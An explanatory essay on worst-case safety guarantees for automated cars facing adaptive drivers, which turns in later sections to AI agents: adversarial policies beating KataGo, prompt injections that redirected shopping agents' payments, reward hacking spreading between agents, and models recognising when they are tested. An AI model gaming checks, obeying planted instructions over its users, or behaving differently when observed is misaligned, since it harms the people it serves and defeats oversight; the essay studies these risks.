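Drivers keep learning while a manufacturer recalibrates its car, so the stated probability may be wrong. A worst-case guarantee avoids this problem because it contains no probabilities. It means the car stays safe whatever other drivers do within stated limits, such as how hard a car can brake. The guarantee still holds if drivers learn the car's policy and change their behaviour within those limits.

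Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gave an early version of the argument about policy-dependent distributions. A simulator that predicts a car's accident rate almost perfectly can still be wrong once engineers change the car's policy. Road testing is also impractical, because a company would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it causes a fatal accident less than once in a billion hours, and start again after every change to the planning software.

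### Staying where a crash is avoidable

Suppose an automated car follows a human driver in a single lane, both travelling at 14.4 m/s (52 km/h). Both cars can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the automated car reacts after half a second. If the driver ahead brakes as hard as she can, both cars need the same braking distance, but the automated car first travels 7.2 metres while reacting. She can therefore cause a crash by braking if the gap is shorter than 7.2 metres, but not if it is longer.

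Reachability analysis computes the backward reachable set, which contains every combination of positions, angles and speeds from which the other driver could force a collision whatever the automated car did. Staying out of this set is less restrictive than avoiding everywhere the other car could reach, because the computation accounts for the automated car's ability to react later.

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, built a controller that intervenes only near this boundary. Each situation has a value V, the distance that would remain between the cars if the other driver tried her best to hit the automated car and it did its best to escape. A negative V means that they would collide. While V is above 5 centimetres, the car follows its normal plan. Below that, it may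 only steer and brake in ways that satisfy

min over the other driver's actions of dV/dt ≥ 0

so V cannot fall even if she does the worst thing possible at that moment.

The team tested the controller on a two-tonne experimental car. The car started beside another, and the two had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do where traffic joins and leaves a motorway. A person used a joystick to steer the other car, which was simulated so nobody could get hurt. Computing the table of V took about 70 hours, but the car could look up values in it 100 times a second.

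When the virtual car swerved into its path, the real car swerved or braked only as much as needed. This was nearly as safe as switching to the strongest possible evasion, and nearly as smooth as following the plan with no safety rule. In another test, the car moved gently aside for a small remote-controlled car that it tracked with laser sensors.

But V fell below zero in all the tests, in one case from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. No collision followed, because the other driver was careless rather than perfectly hostile. The table assumed that the car could change its steering angle instantly, but it needs about two seconds to go from one extreme to the other. A larger buffer would not have solved this, because V is only about 0.5 when the cars drive side by side in their own lanes, and a buffer above that would have prevented the lane swap.

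The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate model of the automated car as well as limits on the other car. Leung and colleagues also assumed that the other car had no more power or grip than the automated one, and they considered only one other car at a time. They accept that absolute safety may be unrealistic on a crowded road.

They also found that the other car could make theirs swerve just by driving slightly off-centre in its own lane. A driver who discovered this could force an automated car out of the next lane. In a simulation that began with the cars too close, the automated car left the road completely. When they added a roadside wall and applied the same method to it, the car braked almost to a standstill.

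### A safe distance and a duty of care

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, point out that a car could avoid such situations only by staying parked. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires the car never to cause an accident and to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. Its five rules are that the car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where it cannot see, and must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

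For the first rule, the minimum following distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may accelerate by up to a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front. With both cars at 14.4 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 and hard braking of 8,

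d = 7.2 + 0.25 + 29.65 − 12.96 = 24.1 metres

If the gap shrinks to d, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again. The formula ensures that the rear car can stop in time even if the front car brakes at B, so if it starts at a safe gap, it never hits the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this for movement along a lane, using a computer theorem prover.

The distance depends heavily on the assumed values:

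| Assumption | Safe following distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 24.1 m |
| Response time of 0.6 s | 26.5 m |
| The car in front can stop instantly | 37.1 m |
| The automated car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 9.3 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that traffic could not flow normally if every car treated the one ahead as stationary, and they want regulators to set the values. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the model as widely adopted and its distances as intentionally conservative. A car can use the shortest distance in the table only if it will brake very hard when necessary, which is unpleasant for its passengers and risky if another vehicle is close behind.

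### Someone cuts in eight metres ahead

Suppose a driver travelling at the same speed as the automated car moves into its lane eight metres ahead. The two cars were already too close lengthwise, and were safe only because they were in different lanes. Her sideways movement creates the danger, so RSS requires her to stop moving sideways. The automated car is driving straight and has nothing to correct. If she continues and the cars collide, she is responsible.

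The automated car must still prevent the collision if it can, and then restore a safe gap. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it slows to 10.7 m/s in about 0.9 seconds. By then the gap has grown to 9.7 metres, which is safe at those speeds. The car needs a gap of 24.1 metres again before it can return to 14.4 m/s.

If she brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as she has cut in, the automated car can brake equally hard after its half-second delay and stop 0.8 metres behind her. If she had left only five metres, it would hit her with a speed difference of 4 m/s, or 14 km/h. The automated car has kept to RSS in both cases. RSS guarantees that the car won't be to blame for a crash, but it rules out crashes only if everyone else follows the rules too.

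Blame can also be hard to assign. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS may hold a vehicle responsible for breaking a rule even when breaking it helped other road users.

The same reasoning applies to pedestrians. If someone crosses against a red light while the car can still stop in time, the car must let them cross. If they step out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the pedestrian is responsible. All of this assumes that the car detects everyone correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensor errors separately, and they do use probabilities there.

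### Hostile for a few seconds

A careful human driver allows for others being distracted for a moment, without expecting them to attack. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, add this idea to simultaneous play. The automated car plans as if every other driver's total cost were

J = hostile cost from 0 to T_adv + ordinary cost from T_adv to T

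where T is the length of the plan. During the first T_adv seconds, a driver's cost rises with her distance from the automated car, so she tries to get close to it. Afterwards she pays a penalty for coming too close. The automated car carries out the beginning of its plan, then solves the game again from the new positions.

In a simulation with an oncoming car and a 15-second plan, the automated car stayed close to its normal path when T_adv, the time for which others are assumed to be hostile, was zero. When T_adv was five seconds, the car swerved outwards. In the model, this discouraged the hostile driver because she could not reach the car before her hostility ended. At an intersection with a pedestrian and a car turning left, a T_adv of one second made the automated car speed up and swerve. The computer solved each game in under a second.

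In the following-distance example, limiting how long the driver ahead can brake can greatly reduce the gap the automated car needs. Suppose the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² for a limited time and then holds her remaining speed. The automated car keeps its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| How long the driver ahead brakes hard | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.0 m |
| 1 s | 8.0 m |
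| Until she stops (1.8 s) | 20.2 m |

A car that allows for one second of hostility (T_adv = 1 s) could accept the eight-metre gap, but it might hit her if she braked for longer. Chiu and colleagues suggest setting T_adv to the largest value that leaves the car's normal plan nearly unchanged. This limits how much progress the car loses, but the value does not depend on how long people are actually distracted.

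The method also offers weaker protection than a worst-case guarantee during the hostile period. The solver finds an approximate equilibrium for one kind of hostility, and other kinds could be more dangerous. The method assumes that the car has accurate information about where everyone is and how they move. The tests simulated others behaving as the planner predicted, so they do not show how the method performs when a driver behaves differently.

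### What standards require

Standards bodies have adopted the idea of stating what a car may assume about other road users, without prescribing one formula. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard that lists minimum assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour for a set of traffic scenarios. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road user, and that Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia are among the voting members of the group behind it. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

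The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an article by the law firm Bennett Jones. The system also cannot rely on software that modifies itself in real time, so a car could not update its assumptions about other road users on its own as they adapt.

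The European Union's general rules, published on EUR-Lex, require automated vehicles to avoid "reasonably foreseeable collisions" and not to disrupt traffic. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the car to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or is already in its path. This is close to a worst-case duty, and it is practical only because the car may not exceed 30 km/h. With a half-second reaction and hard braking, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops within 8.5 metres, and one travelling at 10 km/h stops within 1.9 metres.

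A "reasonably foreseeable" bound can still rely on probabilities. A physical limit does not depend on the automated car's policy, because a car cannot brake harder than its tyres allow. But suppose a regulator sets B at the level that 99.9% of drivers in old recordings stayed below. If some drivers later discover that braking sharply in front of an automated car makes it drop back, they may exceed B more often. The guarantee then has the same weakness as a chance constraint, because how often drivers exceed B depends on the automated car's policy.

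### Safe and still exploitable

A policy is safe in the worst case if the other agents cannot cause a crash while staying within the limits assumed for their behavior. It is unexploitable if no other agent can gain at its expense by relying on how it responds. A car that always makes room can be safe in the worst case but exploitable, because drivers who push in gain time at its expense.

In the merge example from the driving models, pushing in could delay the automated car by 50 seconds, while waiting can delay it by at most one second. A planner that assumes the worst therefore waits, and a driver who knows this holds her speed every time.

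The RSS following distance has a similar effect. A gap of 24.1 metres has room for a five-metre car with eight metres behind it and about eleven in front. After such a cut-in, the automated car has to drop back by 16.1 metres, the distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at 14.4 m/s. If someone cuts in every ten seconds, it averages 12.8 m/s, 11% slower than the traffic around it. Each time it restores the gap, it makes room for another driver to cut in. The guarantee remains true whether drivers are exploiting the car or simply trusting its brakes, as Alhuraish and colleagues suggest some do.

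Blame does little to discourage reckless cut-ins. RSS forbids them, but it holds the driver responsible only if there is a crash, and it requires the automated car to prevent the crash if it can. A driver who cuts in without causing a crash therefore faces no penalty under the model.

A driving system can be too cautious in one situation and dangerous in another. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system. In 36 simulated cut-ins, each run three times, Autoware never crashed but over-reacted in 81% of cases. It crashed in 79% of cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Other drivers could have exploited its caution at cut-ins, and pedestrians who expected the same caution would have been in serious danger.

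A sound worst-case guarantee can encourage people to exploit it. If the manufacturer can prove that the car will always stop for anyone who leaves it enough room, even pedestrians with little to gain have a reason to step out, as in the crosswalk game.

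## Making a safe policy harder to exploit

A manufacturer can discourage exploitation without making its car more likely to hit anyone. The car can give way whenever safety requires it, as long as the driver who pushed in doesn't end up better off. For example, the car could later delay her by more time than she gained.

### Punishment at a one-lane bridge

Cooper, Lee and colleagues tested this idea in an online game much like the narrow-bridge example (*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). Fifty-five people in the United States each drove towards a one-lane bridge 20 times while an automated car approached from the other side. One car always started visibly closer to the bridge and had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

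For the 18 people in the control group, the automated car was always cautious. If a participant drove onto the bridge out of turn, which Cooper and colleagues call bullying, the car backed off and let them through. For the 37 people in the experimental group, the car was equally cautious until a participant bullied it. It then punished that person in the next round, and became cautious again once they respected its right of way.

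The car's punishing policy was a Stackelberg punishment, which gives the car the highest payoff it can get while holding the other driver's payoff to a cap:

choose π_A to maximize V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

Here π_A is the car's policy, M(π_A) is the human's best response to it, V_A and V_B are the expected payoffs of the car and the human, and θ is the cap. With no cap, this is ordinary leader-follower play, and the car always crosses first. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge forever. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents, so the car drove onto the bridge and delayed the human for 18 seconds before crossing.

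In the control group, 16 of the 18 people bullied the car at least once, and all 16 did it again. In the experimental group, 31 of the 37 bullied it at least once, but only 17 of those 31 did it again after being punished (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round".

The payoffs in the simplified game used to compute the policy explain why. A human who crosses first gets about 12 cents and one who waits for the car gets about 10, so bullying gains about 2 cents, while the punishment costs 8 to 10. Bullying would lose money on average if the car punished more than about a quarter of offences.

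The experiment exaggerates the temptation to bully, because it paid people for speed and nobody could get hurt. In the experimental group, the car also honked while someone was bullying it and throughout each punishing round, so the honking may have caused part of the effect. Participants mostly mentioned the lost time in their comments, but Cooper and colleagues found that people didn't understand the car's behaviour without the horn.

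A more serious problem is that each participant kept meeting the same car, which had a record of what they had done. Suppose a fleet in a town of 10,000 drivers can't recognise anyone and punishes whichever driver it meets next. A bully then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving the punishment she provoked, which is far too low to deter her. Nearly all the punishment falls on innocent drivers, who also learn that respecting the cars' right of way doesn't protect them.

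Blocking a bridge doesn't have to weaken the safety guarantee, because a stopped car can't run into anyone. But stopping for 18 seconds on a motorway would be dangerous. Cooper and colleagues leave open how the punishment would work alongside a real car's safety features. Each punishment also delays the car's own passengers and anyone waiting behind them.

### Resisting some of the time

A car that can't recognise drivers can instead resist a random share of those who push in. Economists study such problems as inspection games. For example, a ticket inspector can't check every passenger but can check often enough that travelling without a ticket costs more on average than buying one.

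Suppose a driver goes out of turn at a four-way stop. If the automated car gives way, she gains 3 seconds and the car loses 3. If the car has already moved into the intersection and stays there, she has to wait and loses 9 seconds, while the car loses 5 in the standoff. If the car resists with probability q, going out of turn is worth

3(1 − q) − 9q = 3 − 12q

seconds to her on average, so it stops paying when q is above one quarter.

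| How often the car resists | Average gain from pushing in | Drivers who push in, if all know the odds | Car's average loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.0 s | All | 3.0 s |
| 20% | 0.6 s | All | 3.4 s |
| 30% | −0.6 s | None | 0 s |

Resisting too rarely is worse than never resisting, because the car gets into standoffs without deterring anyone. Even if the car resists 30% of the time, about one in six drivers who push in five times will never meet resistance, so some may keep doing it. If one driver in five pushes in regardless, the car loses an average of 0.7 seconds per encounter, which is still much better than 3.

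This kind of resistance adds no deliberate collision risk, but it works only where the car can occupy the contested space before the other driver does. If she is already moving into its path, the car has to brake and let her go first.

I know of no road test of this policy. Alhuraish and colleagues only ask whether regulators should let automated cars vary their behaviour slightly to reduce exploitation, provided they still avoid collisions.

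*Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for cars to discourage other drivers from cutting in on a motorway. When a driver in the next lane hesitates, the car speeds up within hard safety limits to make the gap look too short to enter. In the following-distance example, a car prepared to brake hard could shorten its gap from 24.1 to 9.3 metres without breaking the safety rule.

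Hu and colleagues have so far tested the system only in simulation. It estimates each driver's style from past movements and gives way to aggressive drivers to avoid angering them. Giving way is sensible in a single encounter, but it rewards anyone who learns to look aggressive.

### Threatening a collision instead of a delay

The same formula shows why some researchers find the threat of a collision attractive. If a driver considers a crash as bad as losing three million seconds, the car needs to "resist" only about one time in a million to cancel a gain of three seconds.

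In the crosswalk example, the threat even reduces the total number of collisions. Everyone steps out in front of a car that fails to stop once in 100,000 times. If the manufacturer deliberately raised that rate to once in 10,000, stepping out would no longer be worth the risk, and only the one pedestrian in 1,000 who ignores the risk would still do it. The car would then hit someone once in ten million passes instead of once in 100,000.

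But the threat can't influence some people, such as small children and people who haven't seen the car, and each of them would face ten times the previous risk of being hit. A guarantee about the risk each time someone steps out would be ten times weaker by design. Pedestrians also couldn't learn such a small probability from experience, so the manufacturer would have to announce it. Drivers, by contrast, can learn within a few encounters that a car often makes them wait, and those who misjudge the odds lose only seconds.

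The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales asked the public about a version of this threat, in which an automated car would "edge through" pedestrians with some chance of injuring a person who doesn't move. According to their 2019 analysis, around 60 of 125 respondents were strongly opposed to ever allowing this, and around 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Several respondents pointed out that deaf, blind or disabled people might be unable to get out of the way.

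Charles Fox, one of the researchers behind sequential chicken, gave the strongest support. He compared the threat to nuclear deterrence, since the car must be able to carry it out but would hardly ever do so. Another respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately allowing contact, which it thought would probably never be acceptable.

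The pod experiment shows how such a threat can conflict with ordinary safety engineering. Soni and Fox had the pod choose randomly between full and half speed, using probabilities from their model. This required them to hide pedestrians from the pod's standard obstacle-avoidance software and rely on the person on board to cut the power. They didn't test a pod that always yields, so the experiment doesn't show how much the random choices helped.

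### Unpredictable and bluffing cars

A car can also make people less sure what it will do without taking more risk. Sagheb and colleagues (2022) tried three ways of doing this: adding random noise to the car's movements, seeking out situations it hadn't been in before, and choosing actions that left people unsure of its aims, including whether it was trying to avoid collisions.

The robot's noise was limited so that it was unlikely to cause a bad outcome, which amounts to a chance constraint on the robot's own randomness. In the drone study, people kept yielding for longer when the robot was less predictable. However, the limit doesn't cover what a person might do when startled, and the third method works by misleading people about safety.

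Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, object to this kind of deception and propose bluffing at odds that are made public. In their simulated intersection, the automated car intends to go in 20% of encounters and to stop in the rest. It nudges forward every time it intends to go and about 22% of the time when it intends to stop, so it intends to go in slightly more than half of the encounters in which it nudges. The bluff therefore keeps working on a driver who knows these odds, because she still does best by waiting whenever the car nudges.

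The odds depend on how far the driver trusts the signal. Peng and colleagues assumed that drivers gave it 60% of the weight it deserved. When the car's software used that figure, drivers waited in 38% of encounters and there were no collisions. When the software used 100% instead, the car's nudges were too short to persuade any driver to wait, and 20% of encounters ended in a collision because the car went ahead anyway.

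A real car could brake, but drivers might then learn to ignore the nudge. The guarantee therefore depends on an estimate of drivers' trust, which can change as they learn how the car behaves. Even when the bluff works, other drivers lose time waiting for cars that were going to stop.

### Hiding that a car is automated

If people can't tell that a car is automated, they have to treat it as though a human might be driving, and the danger that human drivers pose discourages them from exploiting an automated car's caution. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) describes a game of this kind, in which a cyclist meets a vehicle that may be automated and very cautious or may have a distracted human driver.

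Hiding that a car is self-driving helps preserve the original guarantee if engineers calculated it from how people behave around human drivers. But the car also has to drive like a human, since a distinctive style would give it away. Waymo's more assertive driving may help with this.

The evidence is mixed on whether concealing that a car is automated would change much. Drivers in the Dutch field test accepted shorter gaps when the same car looked automated, but most drivers in the British simulator paid little attention to the type of vehicle. The protection from concealment would also disappear once most cars were automated, as in the crosswalk example.

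It could still help against people who target automated cars because they are automated. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) calls this "griefing", a term from online gaming, and describes examples from field studies on public roads.

Hiding that a car is driving itself deprives other road users of information they might need. For instance, a pedestrian may try to make eye contact with someone who isn't driving. In the British consultation, some respondents argued that a machine should always identify itself as one. One company added that police need to know whether a car is driving itself when they see someone with their hands off the wheel.

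### Recording and reporting offenders

With reporting, the car still gives way at the time, and the authorities can penalize the person responsible later. The car's safety rules stay the same. The authorities don't need to catch many people, as with the jaywalking fine in the crosswalk example.

Several respondents to the British consultation proposed making it an offence to obstruct an automated car, with the car's sensors supplying the evidence. Drivers are fairly easy to identify from their number plates, but pedestrians are harder to identify. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox mention reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers. They expect European data protection law to require consent for building models of individual pedestrians. Collecting evidence this way would reduce the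 privacy of everyone the cars record, including people who have done nothing wrong.

These proposals include no measurements of whether reporting reduces exploitation of automated cars. Reporting would probably do little about the shorter gaps in the Waymo recordings, since many of those cut-ins may have been legal. A probability calculated from behaviour under strict enforcement could also become wrong if the police later enforced the rules less strictly.

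### Changing the law or the street

New offences would shift the burden of preventing exploitation onto pedestrians. Michieli and Badia (2018) suggest in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that cities may need new traffic regulations because people could dominate cars programmed to avoid accidents. In the British consultation, the walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any law that would stop people crossing where they wish. A group of officials who manage public footpaths warned that jaywalking laws could cut those paths in two where they cross rural roads. Most of these roads have no pavement, so people have to walk on the carriageway.

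Cities could instead separate automated cars from other road users. Transport for London suggested considering a power to reserve lanes or roads for automated vehicles if they become a mass-market product. Human drivers could then no longer legally cut in, but everyone else would lose that space, and the cars would still need their ordinary safeguards at junctions and wherever someone entered the lane anyway. A guarantee calculated from mixed traffic would also need new data, because the cars would mostly be responding to one another.

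## Guarantees where the other parties are AI systems

In a lane reserved for automated vehicles, software drives every car. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, also interact outside traffic, for example when one shops for a customer and another responds for the business. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two cars that both drive onto the narrow bridge have miscoordinated, since waiting would have been better for either than crashing. A car that cuts in is in conflict with the car behind it. Pricing agents that keep prices high at their customers' expense are colluding.

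Whether a chance constraint holds still depends on how the other agents respond to the system's policy. Human drivers need weeks or months to learn what a cautious car will do, but an AI agent may be able to work out its best response in simulation before it meets the system.

### Searching for a weakness

An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make one particular opponent fail. Adam Gleave and colleagues reported examples in 2020. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid robot had to stop another from running past it. Instead of blocking, the trained robot often lay on the ground and moved its limbs in ways that made the runner fall over. The runner did better when it couldn't see the blocker.

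Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversarial policies against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The policies did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

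KataGo's results against ordinary players would have justified a very small ε for the probability of losing to such a player, but they were almost no evidence of how often it would lose to an opponent that had practised against it.

Suppose a system fails in one situation in a million. An opponent who behaves at random triggers a failure once in a million encounters. An attacker with a copy of the system can try three million random situations in a simulator, and the chance of finding at least one failure is

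1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 = 95%

If the attacker can recreate that situation at will, the risk rises from one in a million to nearly 100%. Training usually finds a weakness in fewer tries than random search because it also uses information from near misses.

KataGo is open source, so the attackers could practise against it as often as they liked. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit how often outsiders query it. But since the attack also worked against other Go programs, attackers may be able to practise on a similar system instead.

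Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. Recalibration lags in the same way, since each new margin fits the previous round's behaviour.

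Go is zero-sum, so an attacker has a strong reason to look for blunders. An agent buying lunch has no reason to make another agent fail for its own sake, but it does have a reason to look for a better price.

### Weaknesses in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace*, by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or a building contractor that met a request, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. The agent could search, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

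The team scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, an agent that buys it for $18 earns its customer $22 of utility. If the customer asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $18.

With good search results, some models came close to the best possible total. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Once businesses know this, their best response is to answer quickly instead of improving their offers, so the habit matters even though accepting the first of several identical offers doesn't hurt the customer.

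For example, suppose three businesses reply to a request and the customer's agent always takes the first offer it receives. If reply times are random, the customer gets the best offer a third of the time, but never gets it if the other two businesses invest in faster replies. A developer's promise that customers would get the best offer in at least 30% of purchases would hold until the businesses adapted, then fail even though the customer's agent had not changed.

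When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The team suspects that agents started more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them. A business with a poor offer might therefore gain by appearing in as many searches as possible.

The team also wrote deceptive descriptions for some businesses, which included fake awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at competitors, and prompt injections (text disguised as instructions to the AI that reads it). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Prompt injections often redirected all payments to the deceptive business when the customer's agent was GPT-4o or one of two small open models.

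The percentages are out of date because much stronger models have replaced the 2025 models tested. Even with newer models, the experiment would be limited because the researchers wrote the deceptions by hand and no agent learned from earlier deals. The results therefore show weaknesses that a strategic business could use, but not how quickly it would find them. Given the experience with Go, an agent's resistance to a few hand-written tricks is weak evidence that it would resist tricks found by another AI's search.

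### A hundred agents that fail together

A driver who finds a weakness in one automated car has found it in every car that runs the same software. This can make an otherwise unprofitable search profitable. Suppose finding a weakness in a shopping agent costs $10,000 and earns the finder 5 cents per deal. If only one agent has the weakness and it makes 1,000 deals, the finder earns $50, which is less than the search cost. If 10,000 copies make 1,000 deals each, the finder earns $500,000.

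Copies can also fail together when nobody is attacking them. Suppose 100 agents each fail 1% of the time, so that one fails on average. If their failures are independent, the probability that ten or more fail at once is about 1 in 13 million. If they are exact copies in the same situation, they all fail or none does, and that probability is 1 in 100.

Most real groups will be somewhere in between. The next table assumes that some of each agent's failures come from a shared cause that affects all 100 agents at once, and that the rest are independent.

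| Share of each agent's failures with a shared cause | Chance that ten or more fail at once |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 13 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Every agent satisfies the same chance constraint in all four rows, so an operator can't tell which row applies by testing agents one at a time. Even a 1% share makes a joint failure more than 1,000 times as likely as it would be if the agents failed independently.

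An operator who knows nothing about shared causes can still guarantee that the probability of ten or more of the 100 agents failing at once is at most 10%. If it were higher, the average number of failures would exceed one, which contradicts the 1% failure rate per agent. A fault that occurs 10% of the time and disables ten agents at random reaches this limit while keeping each agent's failure rate at 1%. Exact copies stay below it because they all fail together only 1% of the time.

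Buying agents from different companies should reduce the shared part, but not to zero. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked 50 agents from ten laboratories. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

Failures can also spread from one agent to another. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes cascading failures in its definition of multi-agent risks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured the spread of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted,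 94% cheated too.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. Seeing a cheat accepted also affected agents later, when they moved to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. As a rough model, suppose that an agent that sees one neighbour cheat has a 44% chance of cheating too. If three new agents see each act of cheating, it leads to 1.3 more on average and cheating keeps growing. If only two see it, the average is 0.9 and cheating dies out. The true chance may be lower, because some agents in the experiment probably had several cheating neighbours.

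A developer who measured these agents one at a time would have certified a rate that no longer held once they worked together. This could have happened even if the agents weren't strategic and only copied whatever was in the record, which would make them reactive agents in the sense used here.

### Policies that other agents can read

An AI agent can show others its policy in advance by publishing its code or letting them run a copy. This lets it make a kind of commitment that human drivers can't. Moshe Tennenholtz described it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

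At the narrow bridge, both cars could run this program:

1. If the other car runs the same program, toss a shared coin to decide who goes first.
2. Otherwise, wait.

Two such cars never collide, and each gets an average payoff of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. In the equilibrium where drivers choose at random, they collide in 4.6% of meetings and get about 0.2 each.

However, a car that always goes could exploit this program. It would read line 2, drive onto the bridge and get 3 instead of 2. The designer could change line 2 to "otherwise, go with probability 3/14". A car that always goes would then average 0.2, so it would do better to adopt the shared program. But that threat works by risking a crash, so manufacturers can hardly use it. A safer line 2 would let the other car pass and delay it later by enough to outweigh the one point it gained. Such delays failed against drivers because a fleet couldn't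 recognise who had pushed in. AI agents could be easier to hold to account if each had to sign its messages with a verifiable identity.

Commitments can also make things worse. Whoever commits first to going gets 3, so each side has a reason to commit before reading the other's program. If both commit to going, each gets −10. Hammond and colleagues list commitment problems among the factors that make groups of AI systems risky.

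The other side also has to know that the published program is the one in use. Even then, nobody can tell how a large neural network will act at a bridge by reading its billions of parameters. Other agents would have to run a copy and watch what it does, which is also how attackers found KataGo's weakness.

If the owners of the AI agents provide copies, a designer can test the new policy against them in simulation before launch and let them adapt to it. The designer would then have recordings of how the agents respond to the new policy instead of an earlier one. These recordings are valid only if the copies behave in the simulation as they would outside it, and only until an owner updates an agent.

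### What 300 clean runs show

Developers often estimate an AI system's failure rate by testing it many times. A developer who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%. This is because a system that fails at rate p passes all 300 runs with probability (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%.

This calculation requires independent runs drawn from the same distribution as real use. KataGo could have won 300 games in a row against human professionals, but the 1% bound would have been valid only for games against them. A test of an AI agent has to use the opponents it will face, including any that have searched for its weaknesses.

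The bound also does not hold if the system behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share r of the test runs and never fails in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only the other 300 × (1 − r) runs are informative about its failure rate in real use.

| Share of runs in which the system recognises the test | Informative runs | 95% bound on the failure rate in real use |
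|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 41% | 177 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that recognition is unrelated to danger. Test scenarios that tempt a model to do harm may be the easiest to recognise, in which case the remaining runs would be the harmless ones.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models were already recognising tests in October 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported in *I think you're testing me* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it. The 41% in the table is for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of the model's samples at high reasoning effort.

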